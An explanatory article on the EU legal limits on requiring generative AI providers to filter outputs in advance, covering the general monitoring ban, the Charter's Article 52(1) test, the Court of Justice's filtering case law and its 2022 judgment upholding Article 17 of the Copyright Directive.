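# EU legal limits on requiring generative AI providers to block outputs in advance

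## What is a prevention filter, and which EU rules limit it?

A prevention filter is any technical measure that stops content before anyone publishes or sees it, rather than removing it afterwards. Large online platforms have filtered their users' uploads for years, mostly to catch pirated music and film. Companies that offer generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video on request, now filter their own systems' outputs. European Union law generally leaves companies free to filter but limits how far a lawmaker or a court can force them to. The main limits date from a time when the disputes were about platforms' filters.

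Suppose a user asks an image generator for a picture of a named singer in the style of a film poster. The request may be lawful. The user could be making a birthday card or a parody, and copyright protects a particular poster, not the general look of posters. But the result could also closely copy a real poster or harm the singer. A company that wants to stop the harmful versions can do so at five points.

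### Five places to stop the picture

The earliest method is the choice of training data. An image model learns from a large collection of captioned pictures, and before training starts the developer can take out photographs of the singer, or posters from studios that object to the use of their works. A model with no pictures of the singer in its data will usually draw a stranger when a user gives the name. This method also removes the basis for every lawful picture of the singer, and it is incomplete because pictures without a proper caption tend to stay in.

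After the main training, the developer runs a smaller round called refusal training, which gives the model examples of requests to turn down and rewards it for refusing them. In many image products, a language model processes the request before the image generator starts, and that language model issues the refusal. The training makes refusal much more likely but does not guarantee it. A user who leaves out a singer's name and describes the singer's best-known video may still get the image.

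The remaining three measures are separate software around the model. A prompt check examines the request before the model runs. It can be as simple as a list of names or as complex as a second AI model that classifies requests, but it assesses only the words. An output check scores the finished picture before the user receives it, for example for nudity or resemblance to a known face. Matching is a narrower check that reduces the picture to a digital fingerprint and compares it with the fingerprints of listed works, such as posters submitted by film studios. A new poster in an old style should not match any of them. All three are output filters, whether they check requests or answers, as distinct from the upload filters that platforms apply to what users post.

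People already disagree about where training measures end and output filters begin. The second draft of the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which accompanies the EU's AI Act, included a commitment to make best efforts against overfitting, where a model follows its training examples so closely that it can reproduce them. De Cock (2025), a lobbyist for technology companies and non-profits, argued in *From Upload to Output Filters* that developers could read this as requiring a copyright output filter inside the model. Another reading is possible, because developers can reduce overfitting during training, for instance by deleting duplicate pictures, without checking any output.

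De Cock's comparison of upload filters and output filters is more persuasive. An upload to a platform is public, and its setting gives some clue to its purpose. An AI system's answer goes to one person, and an output filter has to tell parody from copying before that person has used the answer in a way that would show which it is. The likely result is overblocking, the blocking of lawful content. This argument is strongest in copyright, where legality often depends on context. It is much weaker for pictures that are unlawful whatever the user plans to do with them, such as sexual images of children.

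Who controls the five measures depends on how the model reaches the user. On a hosted service, the model runs on the company's own computers and users reach it over the internet. If the provider of a hosted service (in the AI Act, the company that develops a model or system and puts it on the market) trained the model itself, it controls all five. A company that builds its service on someone else's model mostly controls the checks around that model.

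Once the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the model, anyone can download them and run the model elsewhere. The choice of training data and the refusal training still affect the downloaded model because they shaped its weights. The prompt check, the output check and the matching list are separate programs, and whoever runs the model can leave them out. Further training can also weaken the built-in measures. It can remove refusals, and someone with a modest set of photographs of the singer can use it to train the model on that face.

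*Generative AI, Copyright and the AI Act* (Quintais, 2025) separates copyright questions about a model's inputs, the model itself and its outputs. Which rules apply to a filter therefore depends partly on whether it acts on the inputs, the model or the outputs.

### The ban on general monitoring

The oldest EU limit on compulsory filtering was Article 15 of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on electronic commerce* (2000), usually called the E-Commerce Directive. According to the European Commission's *Implementing EU law*, member states must write a directive into their own legislation by a deadline, whereas a regulation becomes binding automatically throughout the EU on the date it applies.

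Article 15 prohibited member states from placing a general obligation on certain online services "to monitor the information which they transmit or store" or to look for signs that users were breaking the law. It covered "mere conduit" services, such as internet access, which pass data along; caching services, which keep temporary copies to speed up delivery; and hosting services, which store content for their users.

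The Digital Services Act, a regulation, replaced Article 15 with Article 8. According to European Sources Online, the Act has applied to all online intermediaries since 17 February 2024, and EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's official database of legislation, lists it as in force. In the text that the Council of the European Union (2022) issued on adoption, Article 8 keeps the old ban on general monitoring and fact-finding duties but drops the reference to member states, so nobody may impose such a duty on a provider of intermediary services. Under Article 89 of the Act, references to the old Article 15 count as references to Article 8. The Court's judgments on the old article remain the main guide to the new one.

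Both laws prohibit only general monitoring duties. Their recitals, the numbered explanatory paragraphs that come before the articles, confirm that monitoring duties "in a specific case" remain possible. The recitals of the 2000 directive also left member states free to require hosts to apply reasonable duties of care to detect and prevent certain types of illegal activity. The recitals of the 2022 Act are firmer. They exclude a general monitoring duty in fact as well as in law, and add that nothing in the Act amounts to a general duty to take proactive measures against illegal content. The Court has had to work out case by case where specific monitoring ends and general monitoring begins, and scholars still disagree about the answer.

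The hosting exemption, now Article 6 of the Digital Services Act, applies alongside the ban. A service that stores users' content is not liable for it if the service does not actually know the content is illegal, or if it quickly removes or blocks the content once it learns of the illegality. In damages claims, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent is enough to end the protection. Courts can still order a host to stop or prevent an infringement. Under Article 7, a host does not lose the exemption merely because it voluntarily searches for illegal content, provided it does so diligently and in good faith.

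The two rules support each other. A host required to inspect every file would soon know about the illegal ones, so an exemption that depends on not knowing would give it little protection. Metzger and Senftleben, in *Understanding Article 17 of the EU Directive on Copyright*, trace the rules to the economic assumption that general monitoring would be too heavy a burden and that the risk of liability would stop platforms for user content from developing.

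In copyright, EU lawmakers later moved away from that arrangement. Article 17 of the 2019 Copyright Directive makes content-sharing providers liable for the protected works that users post. These providers are platforms, such as YouTube, that organise and promote large amounts of user uploads for profit. They must either obtain licences or take measures to keep infringing uploads from appearing, without blocking lawful uploads such as parodies, and must give users a way to complain when the measures go wrong. Metzger and Senftleben see this as a reversal, because the older system presumed an upload lawful until a copyright owner objected and supplied proof, while platforms that filter treat every upload as suspicious. In 2022 the Court of Justice of the European Union (the Court) upheld Article 17, subject to conditions.

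### The Charter and the Article 52(1) test

In that case, the Court applied the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights, which ranks above ordinary EU legislation. The monitoring ban is ordinary legislation, so EU lawmakers can make exceptions to it in a later act. They cannot make exceptions to the Charter this way, and the Court can annul a directive or regulation that breaches it.

Five Charter rights come up again and again in disputes over filtering, and the request for the singer's picture touches all of them. Their wording is in the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Title II Freedoms*. Article 7 protects private life and communications. Article 8 protects personal data, which others may process only fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or on another legitimate basis in law. The user can invoke both, because a filter has to scan the user's requests, but so can the singer, whose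 face is in the picture. Article 11 protects freedom of expression, including the freedom to receive and impart information "without interference by public authority". Article 16 recognises the freedom to conduct a business, which a duty to build and run expensive filters restricts. Article 17(2) reads, in full, "Intellectual property shall be protected", and the film studio can rely on it. (It shares nothing with Article 17 of the Copyright Directive except the number and the subject.)

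All five rights can be limited under the conditions in Article 52(1) of the Charter, which the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights' *Article 52* sets out with the official explanations. Any limitation must be "provided for by law", respect the essence of the right, and be proportionate, meaning that it must be necessary and serve either a public interest that the EU recognises or the protection of other people's rights.

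Proportionality involves weighing, so a serious restriction can survive if its aim is important enough and no milder measure would achieve it. The essence condition does not allow this. *Limits on Limitations* (2019), an article in the *German Law Journal*, treats the essence of a right as absolute and closed to balancing. The official explanations, which aid interpretation but lack the force of law, link the condition to an older formula of the Court against interference "undermining the very substance of those rights".

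Suppose a statute required image generators to refuse every request that named a living person. The restriction would have a basis in law, and a court might well find that it left the essence of free expression intact, since people could still write about a singer, draw the singer by hand or publish photographs. But the statute would probably fail the necessity step, because a narrower duty to block sexual or fraudulent pictures would protect the singer nearly as well and still allow someone to generate a picture of the singer for a birthday card.

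The test in Article 52(1) of the Charter applies to limits set by public authorities. A user therefore has no direct claim under it when an image generator refuses a request because of the company's own policy. The refusal raises a Charter question if a statute or court order requires it.

### Judgments and opinions

Many of these questions reach the Court from national courts. A national judge who is unsure what EU law means pauses the case and refers questions to the Court. The Court answers them in a judgment, and the national judge then decides the dispute in line with the answer. In some cases an Advocate General, who advises the Court, first publishes an opinion on how it should rule. These opinions are influential but not binding, according to a European Parliament briefing.

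The first generative AI case before the Court of Justice of the European Union has an Advocate General's opinion but no judgment yet. Like Company, a Hungarian operator of web portals, sued Google in Budapest over the Gemini chatbot's use of its press articles, and the Hungarian court referred four questions. According to the Court's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026), Advocate General Maciej Szpunar advised on 3 November 2026 that a chatbot's real-time retrieval and reuse of online press articles can, in certain circumstances, infringe publishers' rights. He also advised the Court to declare the two questions on training inadmissible, partly for lack of evidence that Google had trained its models on the company's articles.

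*Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (2026) deals separately with the training, the trained model and the chatbot's answer, much as Quintais does. One question about the answer is whether it makes the underlying article available to the public. In arguing against output filters, De Cock assumes that an answer to a single user is private, so a ruling on this question could weaken that argument.

### Content that the model makes

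The request for the singer's picture shows a gap in the monitoring ban. Keller and Barata's *Digital Services Act* describes the Act as governing how intermediaries handle user content. The Act defines hosting as storing, at a user's request, information that the user provides. Under Recital 18, the liability exemptions do not cover information that comes from the service provider itself, and under Article 2(2), the Act does not apply to services that are not intermediary services.

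The ban fits image generators badly because lawmakers wrote it in 2000 for companies that carry or store what other people have made, whereas an image generator produces the picture itself from a user's sentence. If the picture counts as the company's own content, the company may be unable to rely on the ban, and a duty to check every generated picture could be lawful even though a duty to check every upload would not be. The same company may also store photographs that users upload for editing, and for those it looks much more like an ordinary host. Whoever counts as the picture's author, a law that forces the company to block it restricts two Charter rights, the user's freedom of expression and the company's freedom to conduct a business.

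## When does a duty to monitor become unlawfully general?

Neither the 2000 directive nor the Digital Services Act defines general monitoring. The boundary comes mainly from six cases the Court decided between 2011 and 2019. In each, a national court asked how far it could go in ordering an online service to prevent unlawful content or sales. Scholars rely on the same judgments to draw the boundary in different places, so the details of each order matter.

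### Trade marks on eBay

L'Oréal sued eBay in an English court over goods that sellers offered on its marketplace, including testers and perfumes without their boxes. It wanted an order that would end existing infringements of its trade marks and prevent future ones. eBay argued that an order could cover only specific and clearly identified infringements.

The Court rejected that argument in *L'Oréal v eBay* in July 2011. Under the 2004 directive on enforcing intellectual property rights, national courts must be able to order a marketplace to help prevent further infringements. But Article 15 of the E-Commerce Directive rules out any order requiring the marketplace to actively monitor all its customers' data to prevent any future infringement. The 2004 directive adds that measures must be fair and proportionate, and must not cost too much or obstruct legitimate trade. A court therefore cannot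 impose a general and permanent ban on selling goods that carry the trade marks.

The Court also said that a national court could, for example, order eBay to suspend a seller who had infringed, to stop the same seller from infringing the same trade marks again, or order it to make its commercial sellers easier to identify. Neither measure requires eBay to check every listing. Some scholars later concluded from these examples that a monitoring order is specific only if it identifies the people to watch.

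### The Scarlet and Netlog filters

SABAM, a Belgian society that manages copyright for authors and composers, brought the first case about a filter. In 2004 it sued Scarlet, an internet access provider whose customers were swapping music through peer-to-peer software, which sends files directly between users' computers. A court-appointed expert reported many technical obstacles to filtering but could not entirely rule it out. In 2007 a Brussels court ordered Scarlet to make it impossible for customers to exchange SABAM's music this way, or pay a recurring penalty. Scarlet appealed, arguing that any filter would have to inspect all the traffic on its network.

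In the Court's *Scarlet v SABAM* (2011), the judges broke the filter down into four steps. Scarlet would have to:

- find the peer-to-peer traffic among all its customers' communications;
- find the files in that traffic that contained works claimed by rightholders;
- decide which of those files customers were sharing unlawfully;
- block the sharing that it considered unlawful.

This required active observation of every communication and every customer. The Court held that it was general monitoring, which Article 15 prohibited.

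Three months later, in *SABAM v Netlog* (2012), the Court applied the same reasoning to a host. Netlog ran a social network that stored the profiles, photos and video clips of tens of millions of daily users. SABAM asked a Brussels court to order Netlog to stop making works from SABAM's repertoire available. Netlog said that such an order could force it to filter most of what its users stored, and SABAM did not contradict this. The Court again found that the filter would amount to general monitoring, although it would have examined only "almost all" of the stored information. A lawmaker therefore probably cannot escape the ban by exempting a small share of the content.

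The Court described both filters by the same five features:

- they covered all communications on the network (Scarlet) or the information that users stored (Netlog);
- they applied to all customers without distinction;
- they were preventive;
- the provider alone paid for them;
- they had no time limit.

After applying Article 15, the Court examined the filters under the Charter. The right to intellectual property in Article 17(2) is not absolute, so the Court weighed it against other rights. Requiring a provider to install a complicated, costly and permanent system at its own expense would seriously infringe its freedom to conduct a business, particularly as the system would have to protect even works that did not yet exist. The filters would also process personal data, namely the internet addresses of Scarlet's customers and the profiles of Netlog's users.

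The Court also doubted that the filters could distinguish lawful from unlawful files, because copyright exceptions vary between member states, some works are in the public domain, and some authors post their work for free. The filters could therefore block lawful communications. For all these reasons, the Court held that neither order struck a fair balance between the rights involved.

The Court ruled against the five features in combination and did not say which would be enough alone to make a filter unlawful. Under Article 15, it relied on the filters' breadth and preventive purpose. It considered their unlimited duration and the provider's sole responsibility for the cost in its Charter analysis. A filter that SABAM paid for and that ran for one year might therefore still count as general monitoring, but have a better chance under the Charter. This is an inference, since the Court was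 not ruling on such a filter.

### One website and one recording

In the next case, two film producers, Constantin Film and Wega, found some of their films on a site called kino.to and sought an order requiring UPC Telekabel, an Austrian internet access provider, to block it. In May 2011 a Vienna court prohibited UPC from giving customers access to the site and told it to block the site's domain name and internet addresses. An appeal court kept the prohibition but left UPC free to choose the means. UPC appealed to the Austrian Supreme Court, which asked the Court of Justice whether such an open-ended order was compatible with fundamental rights.

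In *UPC Telekabel v Constantin Film* (2014), the Court allowed, on conditions, an order requiring an internet provider to block a website. It relied on the Charter and did not apply Article 15. The Court found that the order restricted UPC's freedom to conduct a business but left the substance of that freedom intact, because UPC could choose measures that suited its resources and could avoid penalties by showing that it had taken all reasonable steps.

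UPC also had to protect its customers' freedom of information. The Court required "strictly targeted" measures that would end the infringement without affecting lawful users of the service, and it required national procedure to let those users challenge the block in court. A block was sufficient if it made access difficult and seriously discouraged people from trying, even if it did not stop everyone.

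The Court probably did not need Article 15 because an access provider can block a website by refusing connections to its address, without examining the content customers send or receive.

The question of inspecting traffic arose again in a case about Wi-Fi in a German shop. Tobias Mc Fadden sold lighting and sound systems and offered free, open Wi-Fi to attract customers. In 2010 someone used the connection to offer a musical work unlawfully, and Sony Music, which held rights in the work, pursued Mc Fadden. The Munich regional court was inclined to think that an unknown user was responsible. It asked the Court, in a reference, whether it could order Mc Fadden to prevent others from offering that work again. It assumed that he could comply in only three ways: shutting down the connection, protecting it with a password, or examining all communications for further unlawful transmission of the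 work.

According to the Court's press release *Tobias Mc Fadden v Sony Music Entertainment Germany GmbH* (2016), Mc Fadden was not liable for what users of the network did, but a court could require a password. The password was meant to stop users from acting anonymously, according to the media-law newsletter IRIS Legal Observations. The Court rejected a complete shutdown because less restrictive measures had to come first. It dismissed the remaining option, examining all the traffic, in a single sentence, holding that it "must be excluded from the outset" as contrary to Article 15.

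The Court's statement in *Mc Fadden* is the best authority for the view that a search of everyone's traffic is unlawfully general even if its target is narrow. Sony Music's claim concerned only one recording, not a catalogue or future works. But the Court gave hardly any reasons beyond the wording of Article 15. Mc Fadden also provided internet access and did not store anything for users, so a host might be in a different position.

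### The Facebook post and the "independent assessment" condition

In 2019, the Court considered a host's duty to search for known content. A Facebook user had posted a defamatory comment about Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, a politician in the Austrian Greens. According to *Monitoring duties of platform operators* (2019), she wanted Facebook to stop publishing photographs of her with text that made allegations identical to the unlawful ones or had equivalent content. The order she sought would have required Facebook to look for new copies, whereas a notice-based system would have required her to find and report each one.

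In *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook*, the Court held that Article 15 did not prevent a national court from ordering a host to remove or block information identical to content that the court had already found unlawful, "irrespective of who requested the storage of that information". The Court relied on the recital that permits monitoring "in a specific case". An unlawful statement that a court has examined is such a case, and on a social network there is a real risk that other users will copy it.

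The Court extended the rule to equivalent content, because otherwise someone could evade an order by changing a few words. *Glawischnig-Piesczek v Facebook on the Expanding Scope of Internet Service Providers' Monitoring* (2019), a case note, summarises the Court's conditions. The message must remain essentially unchanged, and the order must specify the elements to look for. Differences in wording must not require the host to make an "independent assessment", a phrase from the operative part of *Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek v. Facebook Ireland Limited*. The host can use automated tools to compare posts with the judge's description, because it does not have to decide whether anything is defamatory. The Court also allowed such orders to apply worldwide, within the limits of international law.

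Suppose the order covers the statement that the politician is a corrupt traitor, posted with her photograph. A post that changes the word order would be equivalent. A newspaper article that quotes the insult in a report on the lawsuit contains the same words, but a filter could identify the article as lawful only by considering the context. Reda, Selinger and Servatius (2020), in *Article 17 of the Directive on Copyright in the Digital Single Market*, conclude that an order cannot cover every post containing the statement whatever else the post says. They wrote the study for the Gesellschaft für Freiheitsrechte, a German civil-rights organisation that litigates on freedom of expression.

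The Court included equivalent content on the ground that a statement is unlawful because of its message, not its particular wording. Critics doubted that a host could search for such content without judging it. According to the law firm Reed Smith's *Monitoring online content* (2019), they replied that a human being would have to interpret the message. The objection has force for paraphrase and irony, but much less for an exact copy. Language models have since become far better at recognising a paraphrase than the software of 2019, but recognising the same claim in different words does not settle whether the new post repeats the claim or reports it.

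Even the duty to remove exact copies is open to further criticism, because Facebook has to compare every new post with the listed text to find copies posted by anyone. It has to check posts that do not match, even if it retains nothing about them. IRIS Legal Observations reported that some commentators welcomed the judgment because it did not oblige hosts to search and monitor all content actively, but that is hard to reconcile with an order that applies regardless of who posts. In *Scarlet*, the Court had treated a similar automated analysis as active observation of all communications.

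### Which rulings rest on the Charter?

The Court (2019) notes in its press release on the Facebook case that its decision also binds other national courts that face a similar issue. However, which companies can benefit from a ruling depends on the law it interprets. The monitoring ban protects only intermediary services, so other companies have to rely on the Charter.

In eBay, the Court drew the limits on monitoring from the two directives, but added that any order must fairly balance the rights and interests involved. In Mc Fadden, it relied on Article 15 to rule out inspecting the network's traffic, and on fundamental rights to choose between a password and a shutdown. In the Facebook case, it interpreted Article 15 without the kind of Charter balancing it had done in Scarlet and Netlog. Its decision in UPC Telekabel rests entirely on the Charter.

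The Scarlet and Netlog judgments rest on both Article 15 and fundamental rights. The Court found a breach of Article 15, then said that it must "also" take account of fundamental rights and found no fair balance. Its final answer interpreted the directives in the light of the Charter.

Reda and colleagues conclude from these two judgments that the Charter itself requires a ban on general monitoring. If so, EU lawmakers could not remove the ban, and companies outside the directive could rely on it too. They cite a 2020 opinion by Advocate General Henrik Saugmandsgaard Øe in support. But the Charter reasoning in the two cases is narrower. The Court weighed a particular kind of filter that was expensive, permanent, intrusive and likely to make mistakes, and it did not hold that checking everyone's content breaches the Charter in itself.

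A cheaper and more accurate filter could therefore pass the Charter test even if it checked everything. A company that is not an intermediary can use the two judgments to argue about cost, personal data and overblocking, but it cannot be confident of winning just by showing that a filter would check all its users.

### Two definitions of general monitoring

One definition treats monitoring as general if a service has to scan all or nearly all of its users' content, whatever it is looking for. A rival definition treats monitoring as specific if the service is looking for something specific, however much content it has to scan. The Article 15 reasoning in the Scarlet, Netlog and Mc Fadden cases favours the first definition, while the Facebook judgment favours the second.

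In a 2020 paper that Reda and colleagues discuss, Senftleben and Angelopoulos defended a version of the scanning definition. On their view, an order in a copyright case must identify the work and a limited group of users whom the court considers potential infringers. The total number of blocking requests must also be limited, because a series of orders that each covered a different group could otherwise end up covering every user.

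The eBay judgment supports this view, since the Court's example was suspending a seller who had already infringed. *Tommy Hilfiger*, a 2016 offline trade mark case, does too, since the Court referred to preventing new infringements "by the same market-trader". The Facebook case is harder to reconcile with this view because the identity of the person posting did not matter. Senftleben and Angelopoulos answer that the standard may differ between fields of law, such as defamation and copyright. Reda and colleagues object that Article 15 applies to all kinds of illegal content and should have one meaning.

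There is some basis for distinguishing defamation from copyright. A defamatory statement is often unlawful whoever repeats it, while one person may have a licence for a song and another may not. This shows that a search for a defamatory statement will make fewer mistakes, but not that it scans less content. It better explains why the two filters might be treated differently under the Charter than why only one of them is general monitoring under Article 15.

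The same study reports that Leistner, a copyright scholar, takes the broadest version of the rival definition. On this view, looking for a work is monitoring in a specific case if a rightholder has identified that work to the platform. Leistner argues that the Scarlet and Netlog filters were different because they also had to find works that nobody had identified, including future ones.

Reda and colleagues call this argument indefensible. They point out that SABAM's order concerned works to which it claimed rights, and that the Belgian dispute involved Audible Magic, a commercial system that recognises only works for which it has reference files. Their reply goes too far, because the Court stated in both judgments that the filters were meant to protect works not yet created. But the Court said this in its Charter analysis, and its finding of general monitoring under Article 15 does not depend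 on it. Leistner also has to explain why the Court ruled out having Mc Fadden search for a single recording.

Saugmandsgaard Øe proposed a narrower version in his 2020 opinion in *YouTube and Cyando*, a pair of cases on platforms' liability for users' uploads. He argued that an order must specify the infringement, not just the work. Whether a video infringes copyright usually depends on whether it contains a protected work, whether the complainant holds the rights, whether the user had permission and whether an exception applies. The answers can differ between member states. A platform that had to answer these questions for every upload would be making the independent assessment that the Court ruled out in the Facebook case.

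A court can decide once whether a particular use of a work is lawful, and then order the platform to block identical or equivalent uses. For the Advocate General, an identical use is the same file, and an equivalent use is one that uses the work in the same way, such as a complete film in a different file format. The order must not prevent users from posting lawful content.

Reda and colleagues adopt this approach and argue that it reconciles all the judgments. On an internet access network, transferring the same file may be unlawful for one customer and lawful for another who has a licence or can rely on an exception for private copying. No order could single out the unlawful transfers, so orders against Scarlet and Mc Fadden had to fail. By contrast, a court could order a public platform to block complete public copies of a work that come without commentary or other context, if the rightholder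 proves that no user has a licence to post it there.

Senftleben and Angelopoulos object that such an order still requires the platform to check all uploads, a requirement the Court rejected in Scarlet, Netlog and Mc Fadden. Reda and colleagues' account explains the results of those cases but not all of the reasoning. Under Article 15, the Court relied on how much information the provider would have to observe. It did not mention private copying there, and it discussed copyright exceptions only when it turned to the Charter.

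Senftleben and Angelopoulos also ask why a court order would protect lawful users better than a statute that imposed the same duty after a rightholder's notice. Both lead to the same kind of filter, with the same risk of mistakes. Reda and colleagues answer that a judge has to weigh users' rights before issuing an order, whereas rightholders and platforms act for commercial reasons and have little incentive to do so. This is only a partial answer, because the filter can still make mistakes even if the judge weighed those rights carefully.

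### Applying the definitions to a single song

Suppose that a court orders a video platform to compare every upload with the digital fingerprint of one song and to block every match.

Under the scanning definition, this duty requires general monitoring and is therefore unlawful. Every video from every user must be compared with the list, including cooking lessons and silent footage, even if the list contains only one song. The closest precedent is the Court's refusal to allow a search of Mc Fadden's network for one recording.

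Under Leistner's version of the rival definition, the same order is specific, so Article 15 allows it. The platform is looking for one known recording, and its software can detect a match without deciding any question of law. The closest precedent is the Facebook case, in which the host also had to check everyone's posts for one known item.

Under the Advocate General's version, the answer depends on how the court words the order. As it stands, the order is too broad, because it would also block a critic's video that plays ten seconds of the song in a review. To distinguish the review from an infringing copy, the platform would have to assess the critic's use itself. An order would be acceptable if a court had already found an upload of the complete song unlawful and the platform only had to block further complete copies that users made public with nothing added. Senftleben and Angelopoulos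 would reject both orders unless the court limited them to particular users, such as those who had posted the song unlawfully before.

The six judgments do not settle which answer is right for a platform. Mc Fadden is closer in subject, since it concerned copyright in one recording, while Facebook is closer in the type of service. The law is clearer for access providers, because the Court has twice rejected the inspection of all traffic for copyright infringements. For hosts, the Facebook judgment makes it hard to argue that scanning everything is always unlawful, although it concerned content that a court had already examined.

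Reda and colleagues used Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe's 2020 opinion to argue that Article 17 of the Copyright Directive was unlawful because it relies on information from rightholders rather than a court's finding of infringement. Saugmandsgaard Øe (2021) reached a different conclusion in his opinion on Poland's challenge to the article, *Republic of Poland v European Parliament, Council of the European Union*. He accepted that EU lawmakers can require certain intermediaries to filter if sufficient safeguards minimise the effect on freedom of expression. He found such safeguards in Article 17 and advised the Court to dismiss the challenge.

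## Why did the Court uphold filtering under Article 17?

On 26 April 2022, the Court followed the Advocate General's advice and dismissed Poland's action in *Poland v European Parliament and Council* (2022). It agreed with Poland that Article 17 forces large platforms to filter uploads and that this restricts freedom of expression, but it upheld the article because other parts of the same text protect lawful uploads.

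### What Article 17 requires

Article 17 grew out of complaints by rightholders, mainly in the music industry. From 2015, they argued that platforms such as YouTube earned considerable advertising revenue from their works but paid them far less than streaming services such as Spotify did. According to Saugmandsgaard Øe's opinion, the European Commission's 2016 proposal would have made content recognition tools compulsory. The Parliament rejected a first version in July 2018, amid protests. The final text no longer mentions the tools and gives users more protection.

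Suppose a user uploads a video containing a song to a platform that has no licence from the record company that owns the rights. Under Article 17(1), the platform itself communicates the song to the public by giving access to the video, so it needs the company's permission. If the company grants a licence, Article 17(2) extends it to users who post non-commercially or earn little from their posts. Article 17(3) removes the hosting exemption for uploads covered by Article 17(1), so the platform can no longer defend itself by showing that it did not know about the video.

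Without a licence, the platform is liable unless it proves that it met all three conditions in Article 17(4):

- (a) it made its best efforts to get permission;
- (b) it made its best efforts, by high industry standards, to keep specific works off the service, if rightholders had given it "the relevant and necessary information" about them;
- (c) it quickly removed works after a sufficiently substantiated notice, and made its best efforts to prevent future uploads of them.

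The record company can refuse a licence, so platforms often have to rely on conditions (b) and (c). The hosting exemption already required quick removal after a notice. Poland challenged the duties to prevent uploads, which were new.

Article 17(5) limits the required effort to what is proportionate, given factors such as the type, audience and size of the service, the kind of works that users upload, and the availability and cost of suitable tools. Article 17(6) sets lighter duties for services that have operated in the EU for less than three years and have an annual turnover below €10 million. They only have to seek licences and, once notified, remove works. If they have more than 5 million unique visitors a month, they must also try to prevent further uploads of those works.

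The remaining paragraphs mostly protect users. Under Article 17(7), cooperation between platforms and rightholders must not block lawful uploads, including those covered by a copyright exception. Every member state must let users rely on the exceptions for quotation, criticism, review, caricature, parody and pastiche, which used to be optional. A critic who plays ten seconds of the song in a review can therefore invoke a right that applies throughout the EU.

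Under Article 17(8), the article must not lead to any general monitoring obligation. Article 17(9) requires a fast complaints procedure in which a human reviews decisions to block or remove an upload. Rightholders must justify their requests for blocking. Users must also have access to an impartial out-of-court body and to a court, and platforms must tell them in their terms and conditions that copyright exceptions exist. Article 17(10) requires the Commission to discuss best practices with platforms, rightholders and users' organisations, and then publish guidance.

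### Is a liability rule a duty to filter?

Poland asked the Court to delete only the preventive duties, meaning condition (b) and the last part of condition (c). The Court refused to consider them separately because it found that deleting them would leave a substantially different system that was much more favourable to platforms (paragraphs 20 and 21). It therefore had to decide whether the whole of Article 17 was valid.

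Poland argued that platforms could meet the conditions only by checking every upload in advance with automatic tools. It said these tools would block lawful content before anyone had seen it, and that a successful complaint might come after the public had lost interest. The Parliament and the Council replied that Article 17 did not restrict expression, because it did not name any tool and lawmakers were not responsible if a platform chose to block something.

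The Court agreed with Poland on this point. It found in paragraph 53 that the conditions require platforms in practice to review uploads in advance, once rightholders have sent the necessary information. It added in paragraph 54 that, depending on the number of files and the type of work, platforms have to use automatic recognition and filtering tools. At the hearing, neither the institutions nor the governments supporting them could name an alternative. Saugmandsgaard Øe's opinion cites an estimate that YouTube would need about 70,000 full-time employees to review the 432,000 hours of video that users uploaded each day.

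The Court concluded in paragraphs 55 to 58 that Article 17 limits freedom of expression and that the limit is attributable to the EU legislature. By the same reasoning, lawmakers in areas other than copyright cannot make a company liable unless it filters and then avoid the Charter by calling the filter the company's choice. By contrast, the Advocate General noted that blocking under a platform's own rules involves no interference by a public authority.

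### How the restriction passed the Charter test

The Court then applied the test in Article 52(1) of the Charter. It held in paragraphs 67 and 68 that a law restricting a fundamental right must contain clear and precise rules and minimum safeguards, and that the need for safeguards is greater when the restriction comes from an automated process. Blocking content before publication can be lawful, but only within a particularly tight legal framework.

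The Court found that the restriction had a legal basis because it resulted from Article 17(4) itself. It acknowledged that "best efforts" does not tell platforms which measures to take. But it held that a law can use open terms to keep pace with changing circumstances, and that letting platforms choose the measures can protect their freedom to conduct a business.

The Court found that Article 17 leaves the essence of the right to free expression intact because the wording of Article 17(7) does not allow platforms to block lawful uploads. The duty to prevent infringing uploads requires only best efforts, whereas the rule protecting lawful uploads "prescribes a specific result to be achieved" (paragraph 78).

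The Court's reliance on a ban on wrongful blocking is the least convincing step in the judgment, because the ban does not make filters accurate enough to comply with it. Poland had called the protection wishful thinking for that reason. Advocate General Saugmandsgaard Øe gave a more substantial answer. He argued that a duty to search all users' content for any kind of illegality would violate the essence of free expression, so the ban on such duties binds EU lawmakers as well as member states. He accepted Article 17 because platforms search for specific works that rightholders have identified. The Court did not adopt this reasoning, so it remains unsettled whether the Charter itself bans general monitoring.

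The Court dealt briefly with whether filtering was necessary. Poland had proposed a milder system in which platforms would only have to seek licences and remove works after a notice. The Court accepted in paragraph 83 that this would restrict expression less, but held that it would not protect copyright as effectively. The Advocate General had explained that removed files often reappeared soon afterwards, so rightholders had to keep sending notices. It is hard to show that a filter is unnecessary, because a milder measure has to be as effective as the one it would replace.

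The Court still had to decide whether the harm to users was disproportionate. In paragraphs 85 to 97, it gave six reasons why it was not:

- Article 17 excludes measures that block lawful content at upload.
- Users have a right to rely on the exceptions for quotation, parody and similar uses, and platforms must inform them about these exceptions.
- A platform is liable for failing to prevent an upload only if rightholders have sent it relevant and necessary information about the work.
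- The article must not lead to general monitoring.
- Users can complain, have a human being review the decision, and go to an out-of-court body or a court.
- The Commission has to organise a dialogue with those affected and issue guidance.

Of these safeguards, the first and fourth matter most because they limit what a platform may block in advance. The Court explained both by referring to its earlier judgments. Dialogue and guidance cannot stop a wrongful block, and a complaint can only correct one afterwards.

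### When a filter cannot tell lawful from unlawful

In paragraph 86 of the Polish judgment, the Court repeated from Netlog that a filter is incompatible with freedom of expression if it might not "distinguish adequately between unlawful content and lawful content" and could therefore block lawful communications. This was one of several objections in Netlog, but in the Polish case the Court treated it as enough on its own to rule out a filter.

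The word "adequately" allows some errors. Eleonora Rosati, a copyright scholar, emphasises the word in The IPKat's *What does the CJEU judgment in the Polish challenge to Article 17* (2022). She argues that if only a perfect filter were acceptable, platforms could not meet the conditions in Article 17(4), and copyright would go unprotected. She also points out that the Court accepted a block on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, although perhaps a tenth of its files were lawful.

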